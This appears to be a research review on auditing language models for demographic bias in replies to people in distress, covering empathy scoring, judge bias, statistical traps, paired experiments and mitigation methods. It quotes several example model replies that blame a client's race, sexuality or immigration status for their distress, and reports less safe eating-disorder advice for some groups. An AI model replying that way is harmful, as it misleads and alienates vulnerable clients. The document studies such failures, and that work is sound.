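The best measure depends on what a service does with the output. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, mainly use calibration, which suits a clinician who reads a risk score and decides what to do. When a screening tool determines who gets an assessment, missed cases matter more. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a test that detects 90 per cent of cases in one group and 60 per cent in another, so people with the condition are four times as likely to go undiagnosed in the second group.

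### Who rates the replies

Clinicians are the natural judges of a counselling reply, but they are expensive and often disagree. Gabriel and colleagues had two licensed psychologists rate the empathy of replies to 50 posts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

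Many researchers therefore use EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed with clinical psychologists. It gives a reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three elements, so the total runs from 0 to 6. Their examples reply to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

- An emotional reaction expresses warmth or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak (1 point) and "I feel really sad for you" is strong (2 points).
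- An interpretation shows an understanding of the client's experience. "I understand how you feel" is weak and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- An exploration asks about something the client has not said. "What happened?" is weak and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

A reply that only gives advice scores zero, even if the advice is useful. The scheme also measures the empathy a reply expresses, which may differ from what the client feels. There is some evidence that clients value expressed empathy. On the peer-support site TalkLife, replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations received 45 per cent more likes than replies without them. Replies with strong explorations, the third element, received 44 per cent fewer likes but 47 per cent more answers.

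Sharma and colleagues trained eight workers to apply the scheme to about 10,000 replies, with an average kappa of 0.69, then trained a classifier on the workers' ratings. It scored 79 to 93 per cent of replies correctly, depending on the element and the website. These figures overstate the classifier's skill, because many replies contained no empathy of a given kind. On TalkLife, a program that always answered "no interpretation" would have been right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for the classifier. The classifier sometimes overlooked a short "Sorry to hear that!" before a lot of advice, and counted "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

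Newer work often uses a model judge, a language model that rates the outputs of another model. Chen gave one the EPITOME definitions, averaged three ratings of each utterance and compared the results with trained students' ratings. Agreement on the elements of empathy was between 0.60 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Goel and colleagues used a judge to look for distress attribution, and one of them checked 50 of its decisions. The checker confirmed 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged and found none in 25 replies it had not flagged. That second sample is too small to rule out the judge missing an attribution in about one in nine of the replies it does not flag.

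### When the rater is biased

A rater's own bias adds to whatever gap exists in the replies:

measured gap = real gap + gap added by the rater

If two groups get equally empathetic replies, but the judge takes off 0.3 points whenever the client writes in African American English, the researcher will report a gap that does not exist. If the replies to Black clients are 0.3 points less empathetic, but the judge adds 0.3 points when it sees a typically Black name, the researcher will report no gap.

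Both errors are plausible. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), racial cues influenced how 19 models rated texts for qualities such as professionalism and emotional tone. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected for names in hiring judgements, because auditors can easily spot a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", while penalties for dialect have persisted. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested model judges for 12 biases, including race and gender, and even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

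EPITOME can also hide unequal treatment by giving credit for wrong assumptions about a client. Goel and colleagues point out that schemes of this kind count an interpretation of the client's experience as empathy. A reply that wrongly blames an immigrant's distress on immigration status could therefore earn points for understanding. A rater who compared the reply with the client's message might notice the mistake, but a classifier may miss it. When Sharma and colleagues removed the client's message from their classifier's input, its accuracy on TalkLife interpretations fell only from 87.5 to 86.0 per cent. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) mentions a later finding that empathy models tend to ignore what the client wrote.

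Researchers can hide the client's group from raters, as Gabriel and colleagues did with their two psychologists. But a rater who doesn't know that the client mentioned being an immigrant cannot judge whether the reply gave that fact too much weight. Researchers can also check the judge by presenting the same reply after each version of the client's message. If the reply suits both clients equally well, any difference in its score comes from the judge.

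### Statistical traps

A researcher can generate 20 replies to each of 50 posts in a few minutes and analyse them as if they came from 1,000 clients. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating a model's repeated answers as separate people makes the results look more certain than they are. A standard correction divides the number of replies by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per post and ρ is the correlation between results from the same post. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Goel and colleagues avoided this trap by treating each post as one unit. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) likewise reports results for 50 questions, although each question ran three times under each of three conditions. Gabriel and colleagues built their paired test from 11 original posts, so it covers only 11 situations,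 however many replies they collected.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that researchers who use a single reply per prompt may mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a test in which a clinical agent changed its action in 8.7 per cent of cases when researchers ran the same prompt again. For decisions about caution with controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9 per cent. If changing a client's race alters fewer decisions than repeating the prompt does, researchers cannot attribute those changes to race.

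Sometimes the effect of identity is clearly larger than the random variation in a model's judgements. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41 per cent of its judgements when the identity details changed, and 1.33 per cent when the input stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88 and 9.00 per cent respectively, so most of its apparent bias could have been random variation.

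With six models, a dozen identities and several outcomes, a researcher can easily run hundreds of tests. Even if there are no real differences, 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. Goel and colleagues ran 36 main tests and used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next smallest to be below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to list their comparisons before they start.

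Yang and colleagues reanalysed a study which had reported that a patient's gender and writing style affected models' medical decisions. When they compared edits to gender and style with harmless rewordings, only 5 of 120 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about six.

Published research can make bias look more common than it is, because journals are less likely to publish a study that finds none. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and found that 22 reported bias. They warn that unpublished negative results may have inflated this share. Seven of the studies dealt inadequately or unclearly with other factors that could have explained their findings.

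Small subgroups cause the reverse error, in which a researcher misses a real gap. With 58 Asian and 47 White posts, as in Gabriel and colleagues' data, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Splitting the posts further, for example into Asian women and Asian men, makes the test weaker still. A non-significant result in such a group is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. The pain audit reports the smallest effect it could have detected and sets a margin within which two groups count as equivalent, which addresses this problem.

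### When another judge reverses the result

Even a statistically significant result may depend on which model judged the answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested this with mental health questions in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025). They asked 14 clinicians and six patients what people might want to know from a medical chatbot, then generated 3.2 million questions from simulated patients. The patients varied in race, gender and medical history, and the questions covered 37 disorders and 48 writing styles. Three small models, Llama3-ChatQA, BioMistral and MedGemma, produced 29,256 answers to some of these questions.

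Three models (Llama3-ChatQA again, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2) judged whether each answer recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinic, or using a resource such as a laboratory test or a specialist. They also checked for false statements and harmful omissions. Copies of a fourth model did the same job together, with some listing errors and others criticising those lists.

The three main judges had identical instructions but hardly agreed. Their average kappa on the treatment questions was 0.118, whereas researchers commonly expect at least 0.60 from human raters. Llama marked nearly every answer as recommending both home management and a visit, while the other two were stricter. On tests and specialists, Llama and OLMo gave the same verdict 97.6 per cent of the time, but their kappa was zero because both almost always answered no and they did not agree on the exceptions.

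The judges also gave opposite results for the same answers. Two groups of simulated patients wrote at an eighth-grade level, one with few details and the other with careful detail. According to OLMo, Llama's answers recommended a visit more often to the group that gave few details, but according to Qwen they did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher with only one judge would have published a finding that another judge contradicted.

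This reversal concerned writing style. For treatment advice, Liu and colleagues found no significant differences by race or gender, although their abstract mentions significant differences across "writing styles, genders, and races" for some combinations of models. The number of errors and omissions also depended heavily on which model wrote the answers and which one judged them.

The study is a limited guide to current practice because all the models were small and nobody checked the judges against clinicians. The researchers also discarded answers that were too similar across versions of a question, so the rest probably exaggerate how much answers vary. Better judges can agree more closely. When Chen tried six models with detailed scoring rules, each model's overall agreement with trained human raters was between 0.71 and 0.80.

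Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how much they agree. This would have exposed the reversal, but it cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. The 19 models in the text-rating study came from nine organisations but showed similar racial distortions. Researchers therefore also need to use human raters and check each judge's accuracy separately for each group.

### Identical treatment or fitting treatment

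All of these methods detect differences. To decide which differences are biases, researchers need a view on when a counsellor should treat people differently.

There is good evidence that adapting therapy to a client's culture can help. *Culturally Adapted Psychotherapy and the Legitimacy of Myth* (Benish, Quintana and Wampold, 2011) combined studies that compared adapted therapy directly with other genuine therapies, and found that clients did better with adapted therapy by about 0.32 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) found an advantage of about 0.52 over unadapted versions of the same treatment. Requiring that every client receive the same words would prevent these worthwhile gains.

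Benish and colleagues also found that the advantage was larger when therapists adapted their explanation of the illness to the client's beliefs. This requires knowing what the client believes. Goel and colleagues cite the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of questions that clinicians use to learn how a person understands their own difficulties. A model that guesses a client's culture from a name and adjusts its advice has not learned what the client believes, so trials of adapted therapy offer little support for those adjustments.

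Supporters of identical treatment argue that it is risky to guess at a client's problems from their demographic group. Discrimination increases distress across a group, but this does not explain why a particular gay client is unhappy at work. People within a group also differ, and some clients mention their background without wanting to discuss it. Identical treatment is also easier to check, because any consistent difference in a paired test counts as a failure, whereas a developer that permits tailoring can defend almost any disparity as cultural sensitivity.

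A service cannot guarantee equal treatment by withholding a client's race or gender from the model. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other details about the client can reveal their group.

Hardt and colleagues discuss an older principle, from Dwork and colleagues, that a system should treat similar people similarly. Supporters of identical treatment and supporters of adaptation could both accept this principle. They disagree mainly about which similarities matter. A client's religion should make no difference to whether the model notices a clear suicide plan, but it may matter a great deal when the model suggests sources of support, particularly if the client has asked for help from people who share their faith.

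Researchers can build such distinctions into a test by deciding in advance which differences they will accept. They might require equal warmth and recognition of risk, allow different helplines, and, like Goel and colleagues, accept an explanation based on identity only when the client has offered it. A reply that gives a trans client a suitable helpline would pass on that criterion, but it would fail on explanation if it blamed gender dysphoria for distress the client had never linked to it.

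## Experiments on replies to people in distress

The debate about whether chatbots show some groups less empathy largely began with two experiments by Gabriel and colleagues on GPT-4. In the first, they changed the apparent race and gender of the writers of 11 posts asking for help, and GPT-4's empathy barely changed. In the second, GPT-4 replied to real Reddit posts, and its replies to Black and Asian writers were less empathetic. The second result became better known. The researchers had collected all the replies by mid-February 2024, from a model that OpenAI replaced long ago.

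### GPT-4 and the Reddit posts

Gabriel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 gave good support and whether it gave equal support. They gathered 12,513 posts and 70,429 replies from 26 Reddit communities related to mental health. Two psychologists rated a sample of replies without knowing which came from GPT-4. Their average scores for emotional reactions, on a scale of 0 to 2, were 0.86 and 1.11 for GPT-4 and 0.23 and 0.50 for Reddit users. One psychologist rated GPT-4 as 48 per cent better than Reddit users at encouraging people to make changes, and the other as about 35 per cent better. A group that got less empathy from GPT-4 than another group may therefore still have got more than other Reddit users would have offered.

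For the paired experiment, the researchers chose 11 posts from which GPT-4 could not guess anything about the writer. They made eight versions of each, in which the writer was a Black or White man or woman and either stated this ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or hinted at it. GPT-4 answered every version in the style of a mental health forum. Crowd workers, who earned 25 cents a reply, answered the same posts as if writing to a friend, with at most ten replies per post. A classifier then scored each reply on the three elements of EPITOME, and the researchers averaged the three scores into an overall score from 0 to 2.

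| Writer | Cue | GPT-4 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Black woman | Hinted | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Black woman | Stated | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Black man | Hinted | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Black man | Stated | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| White woman | Hinted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| White woman | Stated | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| White man | Hinted | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| White man | Stated | 0.49 | 0.39 |

GPT-4's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, while the workers' ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. GPT-4's scores averaged 0.50 for the four Black versions and 0.51 for the four White versions, while the workers' averaged 0.41 and 0.46. On emotional reactions alone, the gap between Black and White writers was about 0.02 points for GPT-4 and 0.19 for the workers.

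Some of the variation among the workers must be noise. Their emotional reactions were strongest towards the White man who hinted at his identity (1.11) and weakest towards the White man who stated it (0.63), which fits no obvious prejudice. Even so, this experiment provides no evidence that GPT-4 treated Black writers worse than people did.

GPT-4's scores may have been so steady because its replies were formulaic. A model that opens almost every reply with the same sort of sympathy will get much the same score whoever it is replying to. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people reliably rate models' supportive replies as more empathetic than human ones, although the models' replies tend to follow a template.

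The classifier may also have missed differences. For the unaltered posts, it gave GPT-4 1.39 for emotional reactions and 0.12 for exploration. The average across all three measures was 0.53, so interpretation scored only about 0.08. The two psychologists had scored GPT-4's interpretation at 0.75 and 0.93, though for shorter replies to other posts. If the classifier overlooked most of GPT-4's interpretations, the "overall" score mainly measured whether a reply expressed sympathy, and is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 understood some writers better than others.

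The second experiment used 878 real posts, of which only 58 were apparently by Asian writers and 47 by White ones. GPT-4 answered the posts under five instructions. Its emotional reactions to Black writers were significantly weaker than those to White writers under three of the instructions. Its overall empathy was significantly lower towards Black writers than towards writers of unknown race, also under three. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or age.

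Reddit users' replies had shown a similar pattern, averaging 0.447 for Black writers and 0.439 for Asian writers, compared with 0.503 for both White writers and those of unknown race. But Black writers got more replies, about 17 per post, compared with 6 for White writers and 4 for Asian writers.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can amplify the bias of human peers. In their example, Reddit users' replies to Asian writers scored 12 per cent lower than those to White writers, while GPT-4's scored 17 per cent lower when it wrote in the style of a mental health forum. They compare GPT-4's replies with other people's replies rather than with its training data, so this would not be amplification in the strict sense even if the numbers were reliable.

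The evidence that GPT-4 amplifies the human gap for Asian writers is not very solid. On scores of around 0.5, the human gap is about 0.06 points and GPT-4's is about 0.09, a difference of roughly 0.03 points on a scale that runs to 2. If scores for individual posts had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap between 58 posts and 47 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 points in either direction. The researchers do not report a test of whether the two gaps differ. GPT-4's 17 per cent gap is also the top of its range for Asian writers, which starts at 5 per cent. For Black writers, the human gap was 11 per cent and GPT-4's ranged from 2 to 15 per cent, so at least one instruction produced a smaller gap than the human one.

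The race labels are another problem. The researchers first tried a classifier that guesses race from dialect, but it labelled 144 of the 145 posts from the community r/blackladies as White. They used GPT-4's guesses instead, which had agreed well with a human check. But GPT-4 could only label a writer Black if something in the post suggested it, so the Black group probably includes many posts in which race matters to the story, while the unknown group consists of posts in which race never came up. That difference in content could explain part of the gap.

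The number of tests is another reason for caution. For GPT-4 alone, comparing two minority groups with two other groups on three scores under five instructions makes 60 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. The researchers used standard t-tests and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The gaps for Black writers mostly point the same way, which chance alone would not easily produce, but all the comparisons use the same posts, so any peculiarity in those posts would appear again under each instruction.

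The abstract and introduction of the paper by Gabriel and colleagues also give different figures. In the abstract, replies to Black posters were 2 to 13 per cent less empathetic than those to the control group, and the least empathetic of any group. In the introduction, replies were 2 to 15 per cent less empathetic for Black posters and 5 to 17 per cent less for Asian posters, compared with White posters or those of unknown race. Anyone who quotes a single figure should check which comparison it comes from.

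GPT-4 probably did write less sympathetic replies to these posts by apparently Black writers, but their race may not have been the reason. The paired experiment cannot show whether race caused the largest gap, which involved apparently Asian writers, because none of its invented writers was Asian.

Newer models may behave differently. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models had almost identical average empathy scores, while the later models were better at recognising when someone was in danger. The comparison did not separate clients by race or gender, so there could be a wide gap in empathy between groups or none at all.

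### Replies that blame a client's identity

Goel and colleagues repeated the paired design in 2026 with many more posts and a wider set of outcomes. From a Reddit community for people in crisis, they took 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts and 153 expressing distress without mentioning suicide. They added 500 posts about self-harm from a second collection. They excluded any post that mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status, so any reference to these in a reply could only come from the sentence the researchers added or from the model itself.

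The nine marginalised identities were gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled and immigrant, and the four majority identities were straight, cisgender, White and Christian. For comparison, other versions described the writer as a student or a teacher, or added no description. Six models answered every version. Two were commercial (Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and four were small models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5, Phi-4-mini and MedGemma, a medical model). None is among the most capable models available in late 2026.

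The models were about equally safe for both sets of identities. Refusal rates differed by at most two percentage points in all but one comparison, and stating a marginalised identity did not make any model refuse more often. Replies that only sent the writer elsewhere or offered empty reassurance also counted as refusals. Rates of recognising suicide risk and of naming a crisis line differed by less than two points between the sets. Recognition of suicide risk varied much more between models. Phi-4-mini recognised it in about half of the suicidal posts, and Gemini in at least 96 per cent.

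Models explained the distress differently when clients stated their identity. In one pair of replies, the client had always supported other people, had lost their only close friend, and felt that nobody had noticed they were struggling. Without a stated identity, the model wrote that this often happens in one-sided friendships, because the people who need us most fail to see us. When the post began with "I'm Black", the model wrote that the experience was especially common among Black people, whom others expect to be strong or happy. The client had not mentioned this expectation. In another pair, the client was ashamed of her emotions, but the model wrote as if she were ashamed of her bisexuality.

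On the self-harm posts, Gemini attributed distress to a marginalised identity in 8.7 per cent of replies and to a majority identity in 0.3 per cent. Qwen's figures were 8.9 and 0.2 per cent. On the suicidal posts from Reddit, both models attributed distress to a marginalised identity in just under 5 per cent of replies and to a majority identity in 0.5 per cent. The gap between marginalised and majority identities was at most 1.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and Llama, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity.

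Averages over the nine identities hide large differences between them. This table combines all six models and shows how often they blamed people of each identity and how often they offered a resource meant for that group, such as a helpline for trans people.

| Identity in the post | Blamed in suicidal posts | Blamed in distress posts | Blamed in self-harm posts | Specific resource in self-harm posts |
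|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 26.6% |
| Latino | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 15.5% |
| White | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini attributed their distress to immigration in 34 per cent of its replies to the self-harm posts, yet the six models rarely gave immigrants details of a service that could help with immigration. The replies to Muslim clients show that models can suggest a resource based on a client's identity without treating that identity as the problem.

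Replies to the distress posts blamed every marginalised identity more than replies to the suicidal posts did. A likely reason is that a reply to someone in danger concentrates on safety and leaves less room for explaining why the person feels bad. If so, the problem would be most common in everyday conversations about loneliness, work or family, which suicide-risk researchers do not usually study.

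Goel and colleagues call this behaviour "compassionate othering", a term from research on medical students. The students wrote about refugee patients with real concern but described them mainly in terms of the hardship they assumed refugees suffer. A client may find such a reply kind and still feel misunderstood. Goel and colleagues did not ask any clients, so they do not know how often this happens.

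The method has some strengths that the 2024 work lacked. With the sentences about students and teachers, at most 1.4 per cent of replies blamed those roles, which shows that not every added personal detail produces the effect. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests. But the judge, GPT-5-nano, was imperfect. On the suicidal posts with no stated identity, it flagged 1.7 per cent of Gemini's replies as blaming the writer's identity. These must be either false alarms or guesses by Gemini about the writer. Gemini's average of 4.6 per cent for marginalised identities is clearly above that level, but differences of a percentage point or less in the weaker models could partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

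Goel and colleagues suggest that the disparities found in 2024 may have shrunk as developers improved safety training, but their data cannot show this. They changed only the writer's identity and measured refusals, recognition of risk and crisis resources. Gabriel and colleagues measured empathy and found their gap by comparing replies to posts by different people. When they changed only the writer's identity, they also found very little difference in GPT-4's overall empathy.

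A smaller test of ChatGPT points in the same direction as the results on blame. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Dhillon and colleagues put 50 questions that people had sent to an online counselling site to ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026. They asked each question unchanged, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was, for example, gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. ChatGPT answered each version three times. It never refused, and its practical advice was broadly similar across versions.

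ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions but only 2 of the 50 straight ones. The researchers judged that it gave identity unnecessary weight in 9 of the LGBTQIA+ versions and none of the straight ones. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested that many gay men use humour as a shield against rejection. A lesbian asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. All three replies comforted the mother, and ChatGPT gave practical advice only when she asked again. This did not happen when the question left out her sexuality.

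The gap between 39 and 2 is too large to dismiss, but these figures are not counts of harmful replies. One of the 39 told a lonely woman that being a lesbian was not a problem, which she might have been glad to read. The researchers counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three answers, so the figures overstate how often a single reply would contain it. The sentences they compared were also not quite equivalent. In the researchers' example, one writer says "I identify as straight" and the other says "I am a lesbian".

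A woman asked ChatGPT whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication could be causing them. It answered as if she were distressed about being bisexual, although her question had not mentioned her sexuality. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as something the model made up, but they used the ordinary ChatGPT app, so a mix-up between prompts or information remembered from another chat could also have caused it.

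A model that is equally safe for suicidal clients of all groups may still be less safe for some groups in other kinds of distress. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online community for people with eating disorders, many of whom use its slang to ask for help losing dangerous amounts of weight. Three recent open models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6) answered each question on its own and with each of 16 short biographies, which gave two facts about the writer's race, gender or body size. Claude graded the replies for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered eating or helping someone hide symptoms. For each kind, it gave 0 points for high risk, 1 for medium and 2 for low. The safety score is the total as a share of the maximum of 14.

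When a biography made it clear that the writer had an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. Without a biography, high-risk replies were about twice as common, even though the questions often revealed the disorder. Scores also differed significantly by race and gender, and most of all by body size. The researchers think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin White women, and therefore give other people less safe replies.

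The two tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the stable safety results for suicidal posts. A person who writes about suicide states the danger openly, and developers train models to respond to it. A request for help to lose 20 pounds in a month may be dangerous or fairly ordinary, depending on who is asking. The model has to judge how vulnerable the person is, and a stereotype can influence that judgement. Body size, unlike race, is sometimes medically relevant, so not every difference in the advice would be a bias.

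Most of these experiments add only one or two traits at a time, but real clients have many. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) combined six age ranges, four genders and eight cultural regions, any of which could be left out, to make 315 invented users. Four models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3, responded to 300 real accounts of emotional experiences as if these users had written them. All four showed less empathy to users described only as coming from a Confucian culture than to users described by any other single trait.

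Adding more traits often weakened such effects. When Llama 3 was told only that a user was 55 or older, its score for exploring the person's feelings fell by 0.67 points on EPITOME's scale of 0 to 2. When age was one of several traits, it made almost no difference. A test that adds only "I'm 60" could therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of age on replies to an older client when the model has more information about them. One weakness of the study is that Llama 3 and GPT-4o Mini often described the user inaccurately when asked to recall who they were talking to.

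Models differ in which groups they favour. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models a stored profile of the user and tested how well they understood emotions. A non-binary profile slightly improved the scores of one version of Claude and slightly lowered those of one version of Qwen. Muslim profiles lowered the scores of several models. If a service switches models, which clients it serves worse could change without anyone noticing.

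### Identity that clients never state

Clients rarely state their demographic group, but they may write a lot before they ask for advice. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether this earlier writing affects the answer in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a collection that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. After each conversation, they added a new question with fixed wording, such as whether a certain symptom was a reason to see a doctor. A medical doctor had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

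This method avoids artificial dialect. Tonneau and colleagues, by contrast, had GPT-5 nano translate their questions into African American Vernacular English, and the translations may not match how anyone really writes.

Kearney and colleagues measured how likely Llama 3 and Qwen3 were to answer yes or no to questions. On a little under half of the 102 medical questions, Llama 3's probabilities differed significantly between Black and White users. Across all the medical questions, both models were more likely to recommend seeking care to most non-White groups than to White users. Qwen3 was less likely to give this advice to non-binary users than to men, and older people were also less likely to receive it.

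These shifts were small, even though they appeared in half of the questions. With thousands of conversations, a tiny change in probability can be statistically significant. For ethnicity and gender, the average effects on yes-or-no answers were no more than about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a 50 per cent chance of being sent to a doctor to about 52.5 per cent. The researchers had also selected the medical questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

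The title attributes the results to the way people talk, but the experiment cannot separate style from content. Some users may have stated their identity. People from different groups may also have chosen different topics, especially since the organisers had asked many participants to discuss their values or something controversial. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the findings may not apply to Black Americans. It is safer to conclude that an earlier conversation can slightly change later advice in ways that vary with the user's group.

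Nobody in this experiment was seeking counselling, and yes-or-no answers do not measure warmth. The experiment still points to a gap in the research on replies to distress, most of which tests a single message. A counselling conversation gives a model many more clues about a client than one added sentence does, and a small influence on each reply could build up or fade as the client explains more.

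### Attempts to equalise replies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how to treat the writer's identity. Gabriel and colleagues tested five instructions, including one to ignore the writer's race, gender and age and one to use them. With the instruction to ignore them, GPT-4's replies to Black writers still scored significantly lower. Only the instruction to use them left no significant differences between racial groups.

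The result is weak evidence that the groups received equal replies, because a comparison with only 47 White writers can easily miss a gap. It also did not hold for other models. GPT-3.5 showed significant differences with both instructions, while Mental-LLaMA, a smaller model trained on mental health text, showed none when it ignored identity.

In the results by gender, GPT-4's emotional reactions scored lower for both women and men when it used identity. The scores were about 1.65 for both groups when it ignored identity, but 1.45 for women and 1.30 for men when it used identity. Its overall empathy hardly changed.

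A general instruction to avoid bias can reduce one problem and worsen another. In *Mental Health Equity in LLMs*, Haider, Gorti and colleagues (2025) asked four models how belonging to a demographic group affects someone with a mental health condition, such as how being Hispanic affects someone with anxiety. The models had to base their answers on three posts. The researchers scored the answers for bias in tone, bias about the group and bias about the condition, with higher scores meaning more bias.

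| Model and instruction | Tone | Demographic group | Mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.6, ordinary | 0.670 | 0.592 | 0.344 |
| Jamba 1.6, told to avoid bias | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.520 |
| Gemma 3, ordinary | 0.771 | 0.390 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 3, told to avoid bias | 0.309 | 0.501 | 0.386 |

The instruction made Jamba's answers less biased about people's backgrounds but more biased about their illnesses. It had the opposite effect on Gemma 3's answers. Judged by tone alone, the instruction appeared to work well for both models.

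Showing the models examples was more reliable. Haider and colleagues added questions that describe two people, such as a middle-aged man and a teenager, and ask which one is a binge drinker, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell. This lowered every score for all four models. The researchers report reductions of 66 to 94 per cent, but some in their results are smaller, such as the fall of about 26 per cent in Gemma 3's demographic score. Adding the explicit instruction to the examples did not always help, and Claude's score for tone rose from 0.081 to 0.275.

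These results come from questions about groups, which encourage a model to generalise, rather than from replies to a client. They are especially uncertain for race, because the original posts contained only four references to Black people and the researchers had Claude write 176 artificial posts to fill gaps in that category.

A more thorough approach is to remove the identity before the model answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, noticed that models gave answers of varying accuracy when the user stated an identity, although probes of their internal numbers could tell true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity. They inferred that the models still had the right information but that the identity affected what they wrote. Their method works in three steps:

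1. A program finds statements of identity in the user's message, and a language model decides whether each one is needed to answer the question.
2. Another model removes the unnecessary ones, and the main model answers the rewritten message.
3. If the service wants a personal style, a model adjusts the wording for the user, and a check rejects the new version if its meaning has changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two steps with 18 identities on four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. They measured bias as

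bias = average over identities of |score for that identity − mean score for all identities|

The method reduced this by 77 per cent on average, without making the answers noticeably less accurate. A plain instruction to disregard identity was much less dependable. It cut bias by 73 per cent on general knowledge, but almost all of that reduction came from one model that started with an unusually large bias. On harmful requests, the instruction increased bias by 32 per cent.

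Nobody has shown that the method works for counselling. It suits questions with a correct answer, where the information needed to answer them can be specified. For the client who was worried about rent, it would probably remove "I'm an immigrant" and so prevent the model from blaming immigration. But a client might write, "I'm gay, and my father hasn't called since Christmas." The client has not said that the two are connected, and a good counsellor might gently ask. If the program removes the first half of the sentence, the model lacks the information needed to raise that question or suggest a suitable support group. The third step would not restore either, because it is allowed to change only the style. The method also does not remove identities that clients reveal indirectly.

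The remedy with the best direct evidence for replies to people in distress is a set of instructions that Goel and colleagues wrote with a clinician. The instructions do not mention identity. They have the model first sort each message into one of three levels of concern. In a crisis, the model must express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency numbers, encourage them to contact someone they trust and ask whether they are safe. The reply must be about 150 words, without general advice or coping exercises. For less urgent messages, the model may offer some practical help.

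With these instructions, the six models gave crisis resources in 93 to 100 per cent of their replies to suicidal posts. The share of replies with at least one risk, such as inattention or false information, had ranged from 11 per cent for the best model to 61 per cent for the worst. It fell to between 1 and 5 per cent. The share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity fell to 0.3 per cent on the Reddit posts and 0.8 per cent on the self-harm posts.

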